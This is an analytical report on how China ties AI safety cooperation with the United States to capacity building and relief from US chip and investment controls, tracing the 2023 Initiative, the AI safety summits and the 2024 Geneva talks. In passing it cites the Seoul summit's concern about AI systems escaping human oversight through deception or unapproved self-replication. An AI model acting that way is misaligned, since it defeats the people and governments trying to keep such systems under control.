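# How China links AI safety cooperation to capacity building and technology access

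## What linkage means and what China asks for

AI safety diplomacy is the work governments do together to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence, such as cyberattacks, misuse by terrorists and the loss of human control over powerful systems. The governments of the United States and China matter most to it because companies in those countries make the strongest AI models. Lim and Kok (2026) describe China as slightly behind the United States in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, a report for Singapore's *Straits Times*.

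China takes part in this work. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles. In September 2026 he and US President Donald Trump agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

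Yet Chinese officials seldom raise AI risk alone. The principles in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) call for testing AI systems by risk level and keeping AI under human control. They also oppose "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual phrase for foreign sanctions and trade controls, and call for helping developing countries catch up. China's Commerce Ministry again raised safety and trade together on 21 October 2026, when it urged Washington to revoke its restrictions on Chinese AI companies and, in the same sentence, hoped that it would "make good use" of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

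Beijing may bring other issues into AI safety talks because it cares mostly about chips and the talks are a convenient place to raise them. Or it may take the risk seriously and want the talks for their own sake, but see no reason to leave out its grievances. The wording of one statement cannot settle this. It helps to know how hard China pressed its requests and what it did when they were refused.

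### Linkage, its three strengths and the side payment

In diplomacy, linkage means making movement on one issue depend, openly or tacitly, on movement on another. *The Politics of Linkage*, a research note that models it with simple two-player games, uses a stricter definition, under which a state links two issues only when it makes its own conduct on one depend on what another state does on the other. *Does Issue Linkage Work* (Poast 2012), a study of European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, uses the term for negotiating several issues at once and settling them together.

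The two Chinese texts above fail the strict test because neither sets an explicit "unless" condition. But using only that test would leave out most of what needs explaining, while including every passing grievance would count all diplomacy as linkage. It therefore helps to sort China's requests by strength.

Suppose two countries that share a river are negotiating a flood-warning system, and the upstream country resents its neighbour's tariff on its steel. A *complaint* records an objection, as when the upstream delegate signs the flood agreement but says the tariff is unfair. A *demand* asks for a change, as when the delegate signs and calls on the neighbour to abolish the tariff. A *condition* is a refusal to proceed without the change, as when the delegate will not sign until the tariff is gone.

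Only a condition puts the flood agreement itself at risk. A neighbour who hears a complaint or a demand can ignore it and still accept the flood warnings, though this causes some ill will. The verbs in an official text are a fair first guide to whether it contains a complaint, a demand or a condition. "We oppose", used in the 2023 Initiative, usually marks a complaint, and "urges", used by the Commerce Ministry in October 2026, marks a demand. Conditions are harder to spot, and a government's actions are better evidence of them than its wording, because it may state a condition in private and publish something milder, or cancel a meeting without saying anything.

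The other side can also make the first move by offering a *side payment*, something of value given on one issue to win agreement on another. For example, the downstream country might cut its steel tariff to get the flood-warning system signed. *Side Payments in World Politics* (Kapstein 2025) argues that side payments work only if they are credible, so the parties must find a way to bind themselves, because no international court can reliably hold them to the deal. Princeton SPIA's summary of Kapstein's research, *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, reports that the smaller the political or economic burden of a payment, the likelier both sides are to stick to the terms.

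That finding applies to chips. Permission to buy American chips would be valuable to China, but it is politically difficult for a US administration to give, and officials can take it back by changing a rule. They tightened the first broad chip controls after only a year. A Chinese negotiator has good reason to doubt such an offer, just as an American negotiator has reason to doubt a safety promise that nobody can check.

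Scholars disagree about whether linkage helps. Its defenders claim that it makes an agreement more likely and keeps states committed afterwards, but Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, notes that neither claim had direct and systematic evidence behind it. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries that both trade and pollute one another's territory. Requiring a single agreement to cover both issues sometimes changes nothing or makes cooperation more viable, but it can also destabilize an agreement that would otherwise have held. Much depends on how each side values each issue.

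### Two requests that put China in two roles

China ties two different things to AI safety. One is AI capacity building, which means helping countries get the computing power, data, skills and institutions to develop, use and govern AI. Here China appears as a provider. The Initiative calls for assistance to developing countries, a greater say for them in global AI governance, and sharing AI technology on open-source terms, so that anyone may use and adapt it.

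The other is sanctions relief, which here means lifting or loosening the US export controls, company blacklistings and investment limits that target China. China wants technology access, meaning the ability to buy or use advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and models, and to receive investment.

The two requests place the burden on different countries. Capacity building costs China money and requires little of Washington except that it not obstruct the work. It may also serve as an inducement to poorer states, whose support Beijing wants in the United Nations. Sanctions relief would require the United States to give up measures that its officials regard as protection against the Chinese military. Capacity building can therefore attract supporters to a safety agreement, whereas including sanctions relief means the agreement must also overcome the older dispute over those measures.

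Chinese texts use the language of equal rights to link capacity building with technology access. According to the Initiative, every country "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", however large or powerful it is and however its society is organised. That principle covers both a poor country with no data centres and a rich one that cannot buy the best American chips. China can therefore present its dispute with Washington as one instance of a general injustice, and object to chip controls on behalf of the developing world.

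China's situation and that of poor countries overlap less than the wording suggests. US controls on advanced chips apply to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. When a poor country outside that group lacks computing power, it is mainly because it is short of money, electricity and skills.

China's linkage also has a doctrinal reason. The Initiative commits countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", and the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson repeated the formula almost word for word in October 2026. If development and security are parts of one subject, a safety text that leaves out access to technology is incomplete, and Beijing would not see including it as linkage. The Initiative's route through the UN fits this view. Five days after Xi announced it, China's ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General, and the heading of the United Nations' *Letter dated 23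 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists agenda items on sustainable development beside items on biological weapons and information security. An American negotiator who came to discuss testing and incidents will still see the result as linkage.

### The American restrictions

Export controls require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad set aimed at China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. Under the rules described in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), sellers need a licence to send China certain high-performance chips and computers that contain them, or goods that will go into a Chinese supercomputer.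 They also need one to equip Chinese factories that make chips beyond set technical levels, such as logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with newer, non-planar transistors. The bureau presumes it will deny licences for Chinese-owned factories and considers those for multinational companies' factories case by case. The rules also restrict what Americans may personally do to support advanced chipmaking in China, and they cover some goods made outside the United States.

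The bureau gave military and human rights reasons, saying that China uses these chips and supercomputers to develop advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and planning, and to monitor its own citizens.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), published on 17 October, closed gaps in the controls by changing the test for a restricted chip. The new test no longer considered how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. It covered any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly performance relative to the size of the chip. This made it harder to design a chip that stayed just inside the rules. For certain chips slightly below the thresholds, exporters had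 to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

The 2023 rules also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it took delivery, so a subsidiary in a third country could no longer buy freely. The bureau added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls, extended licence requirements to the other countries under a US arms embargo, and exempted chips for consumer products. It again cited China's military modernisation, and this time named AI as a tool for military planning, electronic warfare, signals intelligence and facial-recognition surveillance.

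Neither announcement gives accidents or loss of control as a reason. If Washington restricts chips because it fears what the Chinese military would do with them, even a sincere Chinese commitment to test models carefully or report incidents does not remove that fear. Because the safety talks and the chip controls address different concerns, a concession in one does not naturally justify a concession in the other.

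The Entity List is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. It restricts named organisations, whereas the chip controls restrict types of product. The bureau first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Under the bureau's regulation, officials need only a reasonable belief that an organisation takes part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides on additions and removals, and a listed company may apply in writing to be removed. In October 2023 the bureau added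 two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and required factories that make chips for them to obtain a licence before shipping them the chips.

In August 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a programme to restrict outbound US investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024) justifies the restrictions on the grounds that American investors bring prestige, managerial help, networks of talent and easier access to further finance as well as money, all of which could help China develop technology to counter the United States and its allies.

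For AI, the rules depend mainly on how much computation was used to train a system. Americans may not make the covered kinds of investment, such as buying a stake or forming a joint venture, in the development of a system trained with more than 10^25 operations. The limit is 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data. Below these limits but above 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury. Certain uses trigger a ban or a notification requirement regardless of computation. Publicly traded shares are exempt. The Treasury does not review deals individually, so investors must work out for themselves which rules apply to a deal.

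Some of these measures are easier to trade away than others. Officials can rewrite a chip rule or amend an Entity List entry, and Washington reopened the chip rules in its trade talks with Beijing in 2025. In December 2025 Congress wrote the outbound investment programme into law, and the Treasury has until March 2027 to issue revised rules, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The law probably leaves a president less room to offer looser investment restrictions as a concession.

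### Who speaks for China

China's requests often depend on which ministry is speaking. The Foreign Ministry handles global governance and the United Nations, and it published the 2023 Initiative. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo called for the UN to remain the main channel and for a "fair and equitable" system, and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua reported his answer in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

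The AI dialogue is led by the Commerce Ministry, which speaks on trade and American restrictions, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads the economic negotiations with Bessent. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), published in the Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, reports that the first session took place in September 2026 during the eighth round of trade consultations, which also dealt with tariffs, a trade council and an investment council. The same people therefore negotiate over technology access and AI incidents in the same series of meetings. The American side is similar in that Bessent's department writes the investment rules, but the Commerce Department controls chip exports.

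The two ministries' messages overlap somewhat. The Foreign Ministry's Initiative includes an objection to technology barriers, and the Commerce Ministry talks about keeping AI safe and controllable. But the Foreign Ministry talks mostly about the UN and the developing world, while the Commerce Ministry talks mostly about the suppression of Chinese companies.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each episode from 2023 to 2026:

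1. What did China ask for: capacity building, sanctions relief, or both?
2. How strongly did it ask: with a complaint, a demand or a condition?
3. What did the other side grant?
4. What did the parties agree on safety?
5. In what order did these things happen?

The last question, about sequence, matters because the order of events can rule out an explanation more easily than it can prove one. If a safety agreement comes first and the demand afterwards, the demand cannot have been a condition of the agreement. If relief comes first and safety talks follow, the talks may have been given in return for the relief, or both may have followed from a general thaw between the two leaders. The third question is hard to answer from outside because a government may grant something for reasons unconnected with AI safety, such as pressure from its own chip companies, and the grant will still look like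 a side payment.

In a statement on 21 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry demanded that the US lift its restrictions. The ministry was responding to a US order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, and to new sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. Trump and Xi had agreed on the alert system a month earlier, and on 10 November Bessent still expected their meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the AI dialogue. On the public record, then, China wanted the restrictions lifted but continued the dialogue while they remained in place.

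## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and the AI safety summits

The first evidence that Beijing would sign a statement about AI risk without US concessions on chips came in the autumn of 2023. On 17 October the US Bureau of Industry and Security published tighter rules on chip exports. The next morning in Beijing, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. On 1 November China joined a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced AI at a summit in England.

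The Initiative came one day after the American chip rules, but the complaint in it was older. In July 2023 China's representative had told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to secure its technological dominance. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* takes this as a reference to American semiconductor controls. Officials can also hardly have drafted an eleven-clause document for a presidential speech overnight. The October rules gave Beijing a new example of what it was complaining about, and Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) presented the Initiative as a reply to them on the day it was launched, setting China's "open approach" against an American "blockade".

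### What China wrote into the Initiative

Most of the safety content is in the fifth clause of the text that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. China proposes risk-based testing and different management for different tiers of risk. It also asks developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Elsewhere in the text, it calls on states to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and asks "major countries" especially to be prudent about military uses. These aims are general, and China did not define the risk levels, name anyone to do the testing or say what should happen to a system that fails.

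The initiative's claims about access come in its fourth clause, directly before the one on testing. In it, China states the equal-rights principle, calls for open-source sharing, and then makes two objections. It first opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, which would cover a coalition that admits members by political system and denies technology to the rest. It also opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers and disrupt the AI supply chain. A technological monopoly here means control of something that others cannot easily replace, such as the best AI chips. China names no country, but the description closely fits the American chip controls.

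The Chinese original, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is harsher than the official English version. In it, China opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development and "maliciously" cutting the supply chain, but the English omits the word both times. With this word, China accuses the other side of bad intent. The word may also narrow the objection slightly, since a government that restricts some exports, as China does, could argue that the clause does not cover restrictions made for honest security reasons.

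The Initiative does not make its safety proposals conditional on access to technology. None of its eleven clauses says that countries will cooperate on testing once barriers to access are removed. The only explicit precondition makes development depend on safety. According to the first clause, countries should develop AI "on the premise of ensuring social security", which here means the safety of society, not welfare payments.

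On launch day Chinese officials also kept their objection to the chip rules separate from the governance proposal. The *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) included the line on exclusive groups among the core points but left out the one on monopolies and coercive measures. Global Times reported that the Commerce Ministry issued a separate statement that day, urging Washington to drop the chip rules immediately and promising "all necessary measures" to defend China's interests. Although the AI proposal itself contained a complaint, Beijing did not make it conditional on Washington's answer to the trade demand.

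The Initiative remains China's main reference text on AI governance. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu described it as a blueprint in July 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), and China's 2025 Action Plan builds on it. In the Initiative's last clause, China supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The AI safety summits, which began two weeks after the Initiative was released, took place outside the UN at the invitation of individual governments.

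### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Inviting China was politically difficult, but the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered it the right decision. Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, compared AI to climate change, a problem on which countries that act alone will not get the result they want. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) reported her remarks and described the dispute that overshadowed the meeting, which concerned new American rules restricting sales to China of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. Many Chinese AI developers relied on these chips. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department had just issued the rules, listened as China's delegate spoke.

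The delegate was Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology. Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters quoted him as saying that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale". He asked for AI technologies to be available on open-source terms and offered to talk about AI safety with all sides. Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK reported in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) that he also repeated the Initiative's one precondition, that AI development must ensure the safety of society and respect people's rights.

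Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that the delegation promoted the Initiative and praised the summit as an important platform for dialogue. The delegation also called for a greater role for developing countries in AI governance and for narrower gaps in technology and in the capacity to govern it. Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report mentions export controls or the Initiative's lines on exclusive groups and coercive measures. On the published record, Wu asserted the equal right to AI but did not accuse anyone of violating it.

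*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns more strongly about the dangers of AI than China's Initiative did. It focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, along with some narrower systems that could do harm. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which could result from intentional misuse or from models behaving in ways humans did not intend. Its greatest concerns are cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies that include evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing, while accepting that approaches would differ with national circumstances.

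The Bletchley Declaration covers capacity building in part of one sentence, where the signatories "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity and use the technology for growth. They promised no money, set up no programme, and did not mention an equal right to develop AI, open-source sharing, exclusive groups, supply chains or trade controls. China endorsed the Declaration anyway, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The British government's announcement (UK government, 2023) named both the United States and China among the leading AI nations that had reached the agreement.

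China took no part in the second day's agreement, when leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants without China. According to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting. China could therefore help describe the danger on the first day but could not join the discussion of testing on the second.

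### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

China and the United States both have uneven records at the next three summits. The two governments endorsed the same main text only at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi.

| Summit | Chinese presence | China endorsed the main text? | US endorsed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Vice minister, at the ministerial meeting | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | At the ministers' sessions only | No | Yes |
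| Paris, February 2025 | Vice premier, as Xi's special representative | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Very small, by one participant's account | Yes | Yes |

At the Seoul summit, governments tried to make the Bletchley language more specific. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union met online on 21 May 2024 and agreed to work towards a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. As at Bletchley, the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session. China did attend the ministers' sessions the next day, when 27 countries and the European Union adopted a second statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China was present but did not join this statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation*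 (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names nineteen governments as the main participants, and all of them except China adopted the statement.

None of these accounts explains why China stayed out. The statement, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), helps to rule out the explanation that it neglected capacity building. The ministers committed to AI capacity building and called for joint research and talent development with developing countries. The statement does not mention chips or export controls, but neither does the Bletchley text, which China signed.

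The two texts differ most in the demands they would place on a government with frontier developers on its territory. In Seoul, ministers acknowledged a role in promoting credible external evaluation of models that could pose severe risks. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds beyond which a risk would count as severe. The dangerous abilities they listed included meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and the capacity to escape human oversight through deception or unapproved self-replication. Beijing may have disliked these specifics, or disliked joining a text that relied on a network that had excluded China from its founding session. Both guesses fit the facts, but no official confirmed either.

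China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who ranked well above Wu, to the Paris summit and joined its declaration, which had 61 signatories according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States refused to sign, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported, and Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector". According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), Zhang cited the 2023 Initiative and called for more inclusive AI and better global governance. Xinhua's account does not mention American controls, which were still in force.

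By the Paris summit, safety had become a smaller part of the programme. The summit's five themes included the future of work, innovation and culture, and trust in AI. China's signature there is therefore weaker evidence of its attitude to catastrophic risk than its signature at Bletchley.

At a side event in Paris, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said AI safety governance should "transcend geopolitical interference", according to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS. Taken at face value, this is an argument against linkage, because it asks governments to keep safety work separate from their rivalry. A listener in Beijing could also hear it as a complaint that American restrictions are the interference.

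The only recorded explanation for a thin Chinese presence at a summit concerns New Delhi, whose dates, 16 to 20 February 2026, overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday. One participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. China still endorsed the nonbinding New Delhi Declaration, as did the United States, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Early reports counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), on the Indian public information site Vikaspedia, later gave 91.

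India had moved the summit's emphasis from frontier risk to development. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists democratising AI resources, economic growth, social empowerment, and secure and trusted systems among the declaration's seven pillars. The endorsers also affirmed respect for national sovereignty and a fair sharing of AI's benefits. This is close to what China had asked for in 2023, so Beijing had little reason to stay out. The useful evidence for whether China will endorse a warning about frontier risk is still that it did so at Bletchley but not at Seoul.

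### Answers to the five questions

In 2023 China asked for capacity building and objected to technology restrictions. It raised capacity building at the Bletchley Park summit, and its strongest objection to the restrictions was a demand in a Commerce Ministry statement. It received no concessions on chips, and the main US chip rule took effect on 16 November, two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

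The Declaration mentions capacity building, but this is weak evidence of a concession to China, because India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also took part and had their own reasons to want it. The Seoul ministers later included a longer passage on the subject in a statement that China did not join.

Sanctions relief cannot have been a condition of China's signing the Declaration. The United States tightened the rules, and China demanded their withdrawal the next day. China then signed even though the United States had not met this demand.

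However, the Declaration committed its signatories to little on safety. It contains no inspections, no limits on training and no duty to report incidents. Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy officer of the Indian technology company Wipro, told CNBC that she hoped for "real teeth" by the next summit. Signing also gave China a place among the leading AI powers and an audience for the Initiative. A government with a serious grievance can accept such an offer without dropping the grievance, but it might respond differently to a text that required it to open its laboratories to foreign testers.

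China came closest to setting a condition three weeks after the signature, when officials briefed foreign and domestic journalists on the Initiative in Beijing on 24 November. Gao Lin, a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, criticised the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain and asked, "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* summarises his point as common development being a prerequisite for common governance.

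That principle would have required Beijing to refuse talks until the controls were lifted, but Gao announced no such refusal. At the same briefing, Liu Bochao of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said his ministry would carry out the agreement Xi and President Joe Biden had reached that month to open a government dialogue on AI.

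## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the end of the first US–China channel

Xi and Biden had made that agreement on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California, four weeks after Washington announced its tightened chip rules. It opened the first official US–China channel on AI, but the two governments described it differently from the start in their readouts, the summaries each published of the meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "government talks on AI" as an area of cooperation next to a working group on narcotics and does not mention risks.

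At Woodside, Xi also said that American export controls, investment screening and unilateral sanctions seriously hurt China's interests, and he asked Washington to "adopt tangible steps to lift its unilateral sanctions". The Chinese readout does not tie this demand to the AI talks. Chinese officials wrote that the two militaries would resume high-level contact "on the basis of equality and respect", but they attached no such terms to AI.

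Biden told Xi that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technology from being used to undermine its security. American officials left Xi's demand out of their readout, but listed "export control enforcement" among the subjects for separate working-level consultations. They therefore already intended to discuss the controls elsewhere, and to discuss only their enforcement.

### What each side planned to discuss

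Six months later the governments announced a meeting in Geneva. China's Foreign Ministry said it would cover the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last phrase left room for China to raise its objections over chips. An American official who briefed reporters described a narrower meeting about risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", but also called it a chance to "directly communicate respective areas of concern". Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reports that one American concern was the Chinese military's growing use of AI.

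Neither side planned to leave Geneva with an agreement. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han 2024) reports American officials as saying that the two sides would explain their domestic rules and compare what they meant by "risk" and "safety". The officials expected no joint statement, so the lack of one is poor evidence that the dispute over chips spoiled the meeting.

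### One meeting, two readouts

The delegations met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

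The American delegation included the Commerce Department, but China's Commerce Ministry was not on the list.

The White House published the American account of the talks in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and the Chinese government published its own through CGTN in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
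|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To discuss AI "risk and safety" | To exchange views on AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| Mandate from the presidents | Experts should address the risks of advanced AI systems | The "important consensus" of San Francisco, with no content given |
| Risks named | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | None in particular |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in developing and developed countries | Social and economic development; technology that is beneficial, safe and fair |
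| Global governance | A consensus that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | The United Nations as the main channel; a global framework and standards |
| Objection to the other side | China's misuse of AI | US "restrictions and repression" of China in AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Keep implementing the San Francisco consensus |

Neither government mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or nuclear weapons in its readout, although The Japan Times reported that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. The Bletchley Declaration, which both countries had endorsed six months earlier, is far more specific about the risks than either readout.

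In the Bletchley text, "misuse" referred mostly to malicious people with access to a powerful model, but in Geneva the Americans applied the word to the Chinese government and did not explain it in public. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses.

China's protest was milder than what Xi had said at Woodside. Chinese officials wrote that they had "made clear" a "solemn position" on the restrictions (Geopolitechs translates the phrase as "stern stance"). In the published text, they did not request any change or mention chips or export controls by name.

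The Chinese readout does not mention capacity building, and the Americans were the ones who brought up developing countries. Offers of capacity building help Beijing mainly with poorer states, and none took part in the talks.

### What people said about the meeting later

People who attended the Geneva talks described a less balanced exchange than the published summaries, which suggest a polite meeting with one objection from each side. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese had sent foreign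 policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also blames a mismatch between the delegations for the drift into politics and trade.

The list of participants only partly supports this. China sent officials from the ministries that deal with science, industry and the internet, and Chhabra and Center held policy posts. The delegations differed more clearly in who led them. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, whereas Yang's department handles the whole relationship with the United States, and a diplomat in that position would be expected to raise Beijing's main grievances at any meeting with Americans.

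Singer adds that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. Singer does not say who proposed it, or whether anyone formally proposed it in Geneva. If Chinese officials did, they were offering a trade, which goes well beyond the protest in their readout.

A common weakness of these accounts is that they come from Americans or from analysts in Washington. The Chinese government has confirmed that it brought up the restrictions, but not that it dismissed the risks.

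Former American officials disagree about why the Chinese delegation turned to chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that companies would soon build AI with general human abilities, and so found talk of extreme risks rather abstract. He also thought that they naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing was so indifferent, because Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. According to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks that China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up.

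Sullivan's and McGuire's explanations lead to different advice. If Chinese officials did not believe in the danger, access to better chips would not have led to much real work on safety. If they did believe in it and were holding back, a concession might have brought cooperation while inviting the same tactic at the next meeting. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so the idea was not new to Beijing, but the signature does not show how urgent Chinese officials thought the danger was. Sullivan recalls that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi wanted a channel but expected it to develop slowly.

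### The second session that never came

Geneva was the only session held under Biden. China may have refused to return until Washington loosened its export controls, as it had just done something similar on another subject.

In November 2023 the two governments held talks on nuclear arms control. On 17 July 2024 Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. In June the United States had announced packages that included $300 million in F-16 parts and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions. Lin said explicitly that China would continue talks only if Washington respected China's "core interests" and created the "necessary conditions", according to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024). *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (DW,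 2024) reports that the ministry held the United States "fully" responsible.

Six weeks later, by contrast, China agreed to more talks on AI when Sullivan met Wang Yi outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), Wang urged the United States to end its suppression of Chinese trade and technology, and the two sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". CGTN reported that Yang Tao, who had led the Geneva delegation, repeated the commitment at a press briefing the next day.

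At that briefing he also listed China's four "red lines": Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. Beijing regards the chip controls as an attack on the right to development. By its own account, both the arms sales and the chip controls touched a red line that summer, but Beijing suspended talks only over the arms sales.

The Americans did not mention a second round. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) referred only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk and to the US intention to keep protecting advanced technology.

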